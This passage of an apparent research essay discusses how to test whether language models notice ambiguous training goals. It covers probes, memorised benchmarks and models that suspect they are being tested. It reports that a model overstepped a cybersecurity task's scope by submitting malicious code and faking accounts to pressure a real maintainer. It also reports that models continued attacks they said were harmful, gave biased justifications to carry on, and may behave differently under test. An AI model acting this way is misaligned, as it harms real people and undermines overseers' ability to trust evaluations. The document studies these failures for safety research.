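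A model can also encode something without mentioning it. The closest evidence is about distinguishing tests from ordinary use, not about noticing ambiguous goals. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A simple probe on each model's activations separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a language model judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The probe's score for a prompt also poorly predicted whether the response would mention a test.

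Benchmark prompts and users' prompts also differ in style and subject, so the probe may partly have picked up those differences. But when the researchers shifted the activations of four of the models towards the "test" side, those models mentioned being tested more often. The internal signal could therefore affect what the models wrote, though it seldom did without this intervention. If goal ambiguity works similarly, a frontier model could have a high $r$ but a low hit rate.

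### A good guess or a failure to notice

Unlike a CoinRun agent, a language model starts with the background knowledge that people usually want coins, so after the same ambiguous training it might reasonably assign a 95% probability to the designer having wanted the coin. If mistakes would do little harm, it should go for the coin without asking. A test that counted every failure to flag a moved coin as a miss would penalise this sensible decision.

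A model that never considered the wall could also go for the coin without comment, so this behavior doesn't show whether a model noticed the ambiguity. Background knowledge also helps only when the designer wants the usual thing. If the designer were measuring how far players can run, the intended goal would be the wall, and the model's guess would be wrong.

One way to distinguish a guess from a failure to notice is to change the stakes. Suppose a question takes one minute of someone's time. A model that sees a 5% chance of being wrong should ask when an error would take more than 20 minutes to fix. A model that has considered only one goal has no reason to ask at any stakes. The test also needs a version in which training settled the goal, to catch a model that asks whenever the stakes are high:

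| Model | Goal ambiguous, 10-minute error | Goal ambiguous, 60-minute error | Goal clear, 60-minute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the rival goal a 5% chance | Acts | Asks | Acts |
| Has considered only one goal | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Asks whenever stakes are high | Acts | Asks | Asks |

Another way is to use goals about which people have no usual preference. A designer could reward an agent for reaching one invented symbol that always appears beside another. A model that relied on its knowledge of games in CoinRun couldn't do so here and should ask more often. Dispatch partly does this with its fictional charter, but people do have views about whether rules should come before profit. With invented symbols, if the model still didn't ask when the stakes were high, that would be much better evidence that it hadn't noticed the ambiguity.

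### Having read about the puzzle

CoinRun and Waterbirds have been public for years, so current models have very likely trained on descriptions of them. A model that recognises the moved coin from a research paper could flag the ambiguity without working out anything about its own training, which would raise the detection rate. It could also remember that the coin is the intended goal and collect it without comment, which would lower the rate.

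Some models have memorized benchmark tests, though the extent varies a lot between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, keep writing after they had answered a benchmark question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval along with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

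Recall can also override the instructions a model is given. The paper describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker in which Kimi K3.1 stated hidden grading rules as if they were its instructions in 23% of attempts. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old one. In a replication, one task was to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, with no vocal ranges given. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden test checked. Choirs have conventional ranges, so musical knowledge might explain some of that example, but it is a poor explanation for why the model ignored an edited instruction.

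A designer can check whether a model is relying on recall by disguising the testbed. For example, CoinRun's coin beside a wall could become a parcel that a delivery robot always finds beside a blue door. If a model flags 90% of moved coins but only 50% of moved parcels, up to 40 percentage points of its CoinRun score may come from familiarity with CoinRun. The designer would also need to check that the robot task isn't harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on a modified set of 89 coding tasks, a drop that could reflect both lost familiarity and added difficulty.

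New material does seem to help. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three frontier models correctly guessed a hidden answer option less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. But a model could still recognise a new story as the same kind of puzzle, in which a reward always appears with something irrelevant.

### Suspecting a test

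A model can suspect that it is being tested even if it doesn't remember the particular test. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it suspected this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that Opus 4.6 went further, working out which benchmark it was in and decrypting the answers.

Changing a test's format may hide it from small models but not from larger ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with at most 14 billion parameters whether prompts came from tests or ordinary use. For models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons. For models with around 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved remembering benchmarks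 or working out the prompt's purpose. These are the models' own explanations, which may not match how they decided.

An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, shows that the effect on behaviour is hard to measure. In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, though no harm resulted.

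For the institute's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the later models were better behaved or better at recognising the test. In an assessment of similar incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models and tentatively credited changes in training. Better behaviour and better test recognition could each explain part of the difference.

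In a test of goal ambiguity, a model that suspects researchers are checking its caution may ask more clarifying questions than it would in ordinary use, even when the goal is clear. A model that thinks its environment is simulated may ask fewer, because a mistake would do no damage. In 89% of the simulated runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. Comparing how often a model flags ambiguity in runs with and without such statements would help show the effect of suspicion, but a model can suspect a test without writing so.

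### Noticing and going ahead

Järviniemi and colleagues also compared models' actions with their answers to questions. During long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the challenge. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

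After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that this would harm real people. This gap between answers and behavior depends partly on the question, since just three models showed it clearly when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

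The models may have recognised the harm and gone ahead anyway, or they may have considered it only when they were asked about it. Their written reasoning doesn't settle this, because explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in 11–57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, and was absent from the rest. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

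When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, it also became more likely over time to say that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence didn't support this. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helps to complete tasks, but their evidence for this is indirect.

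A model with that bias might interpret an ambiguous goal in whichever way is easier to complete. Designers could test for this by making the coin easier to reach in half the levels and the wall easier to reach in the other half. If the model flags the ambiguity mainly when both are hard to reach, its flags depend on the difficulty of the goals as well as on what training left ambiguous.

The incident was about the scope of a task, the model could read the relevant facts in its summary, and the experiments covered only cybersecurity challenges. The gap may be much larger or smaller for an ambiguity left by training. But it is large enough that a tester should separately record whether the model flags the ambiguity unprompted, how it answers a separate question about it, and what it does. A correct answer that the goal is unsettled doesn't protect anyone if the model then acts without checking.

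### What a high rate supports

Suppose a frontier model flags the ambiguity in 90% of cases where the coin has been moved, and raises few false alarms when the goal is clear. This supports the claim that it can tell the two possible goals apart and report the ambiguity under test conditions. If the rate holds when the test is disguised, the model is much less likely to be recalling the test from its training data. The result is better evidence about ordinary use if the rate also holds in runs where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test.

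A high rate of recognizing ambiguity in answers to a direct question is weaker evidence. It shows that the model can make the judgement when prompted, as Mythos 5 could about the maintainer. A developer who wants the model to stop and ask needs evidence that it often asks unprompted, before taking the action in question.

### What a low rate supports

A small agent may rarely flag ambiguity only because it never encoded one of the goals. This is less likely for a frontier model, at least when the goal involves an obvious feature such as a coin. The frontier model may instead have made a reasonable guess, or noticed the ambiguity without reporting it, so a low rate of flagging doesn't show that it can't detect ambiguity.

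It does show that people can't rely on the model's flags in that setting. If the model fails to flag 80% of ambiguous cases, its supervisor has the same problem whatever the reason, unless most of the model's guesses are right. But the remedy depends on the reason. More pretraining might help a model that can't encode the feature, but it would do little for one that notices the conflict and proceeds without flagging it.

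### What a trend across sizes supports

If larger models in a family flag more ambiguities on CoinRun, the trend might reflect how well they remember CoinRun, so it may not extend to models nobody has tested. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work in which larger models made more use of test items they had memorised.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, examined 11 models from three families and found that test recognition didn't rise smoothly with size within a family either. A researcher who tests only two or three sizes could easily mistake part of an uneven pattern for a steady trend.

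Rates of misconduct can also rise and then fall across models. In the simulated challenges, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs, and the more capable Mythos 5 did so in 60%. The rate was 1% or less in the later Anthropic models. Many of the Opus 4.8 runs ended early because the model ran out of room for text, so 8% may be too low. Across three OpenAI models, the rate rose from 0% to 7% to 32%. The models in both series differ in training as well as capability, so neither series isolates the effect of capability.

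A detection rate that falls as models get larger isn't necessarily a problem, since larger models may ask less because they guess the intended goal better. If so, they should still ask when the stakes are high or the symbols are invented. A trend is most informative when researchers report it separately for disguised testbeds and hold the false-alarm rate constant across model sizes.

### Whether scale supplies the missing ability

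Some alignment researchers think these refinements miss the main problem. In their view, extending a goal to new situations is a distinct ability that people have and current AI systems lack, and making models larger won't supply it. People notice that a situation doesn't fit, pick out the features that matter and then reason about what to do. Language models are good at the reasoning, because text is full of it. People do much of the noticing and selecting without putting it into words, so models can't learn those steps as easily from text.

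The argument also relies on a difference between facts and values. More observations can correct a model's wrong belief about how objects fall, but they need not contradict a goal it has extended wrongly. For example, more levels with the coin at the wall can't show that the wall is the wrong goal. Engineers can add examples to fix each failure they discover, which raises benchmark scores but leaves undiscovered failures in place. On this view, a high detection rate on a familiar testbed probably reflects another fix of this kind.

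The best reply is that noticing an unsettled goal is easier than settling it correctly. Whether the training evidence fits both the coin and the wall as goals is a factual question. Researchers know the answer for ambiguities they planted, so they can train models to give that answer and test them on other pairs of goals. A model could learn to do this without knowing which goal people would prefer. Saparina and Lapata provide some precedent. Their small model learned to list the readings of ambiguous questions and did so for databases it hadn't trained on, though those ambiguities were in the prompt rather than in the training evidence.

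Mythos 5 complicates the argument for both sides. It could often judge correctly that an attack was out of scope, so it didn't lack the ability to judge in those cases. But those who think an ability is missing also say that good judgement has to guide a system's goals from the start, and the model's judgement evidently didn't guide its actions. The reply is more convincing about detecting ambiguity than about acting well after detecting it.

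Researchers could test the claim about detection by training models of several sizes on ambiguous data, using disguised pairs of goals that no earlier training had covered. They would use probes to estimate how often each model encodes the difference between the goals, and the hit rate to measure how often it flags that difference. If larger models encoded more of the differences but did not flag a larger share of those they encoded, even with high stakes and invented symbols, that would support the view that models lack something they need for detection. If the share rose without more false alarms, scale would be improving detection, at least for the kinds of ambiguity that designers can plant.
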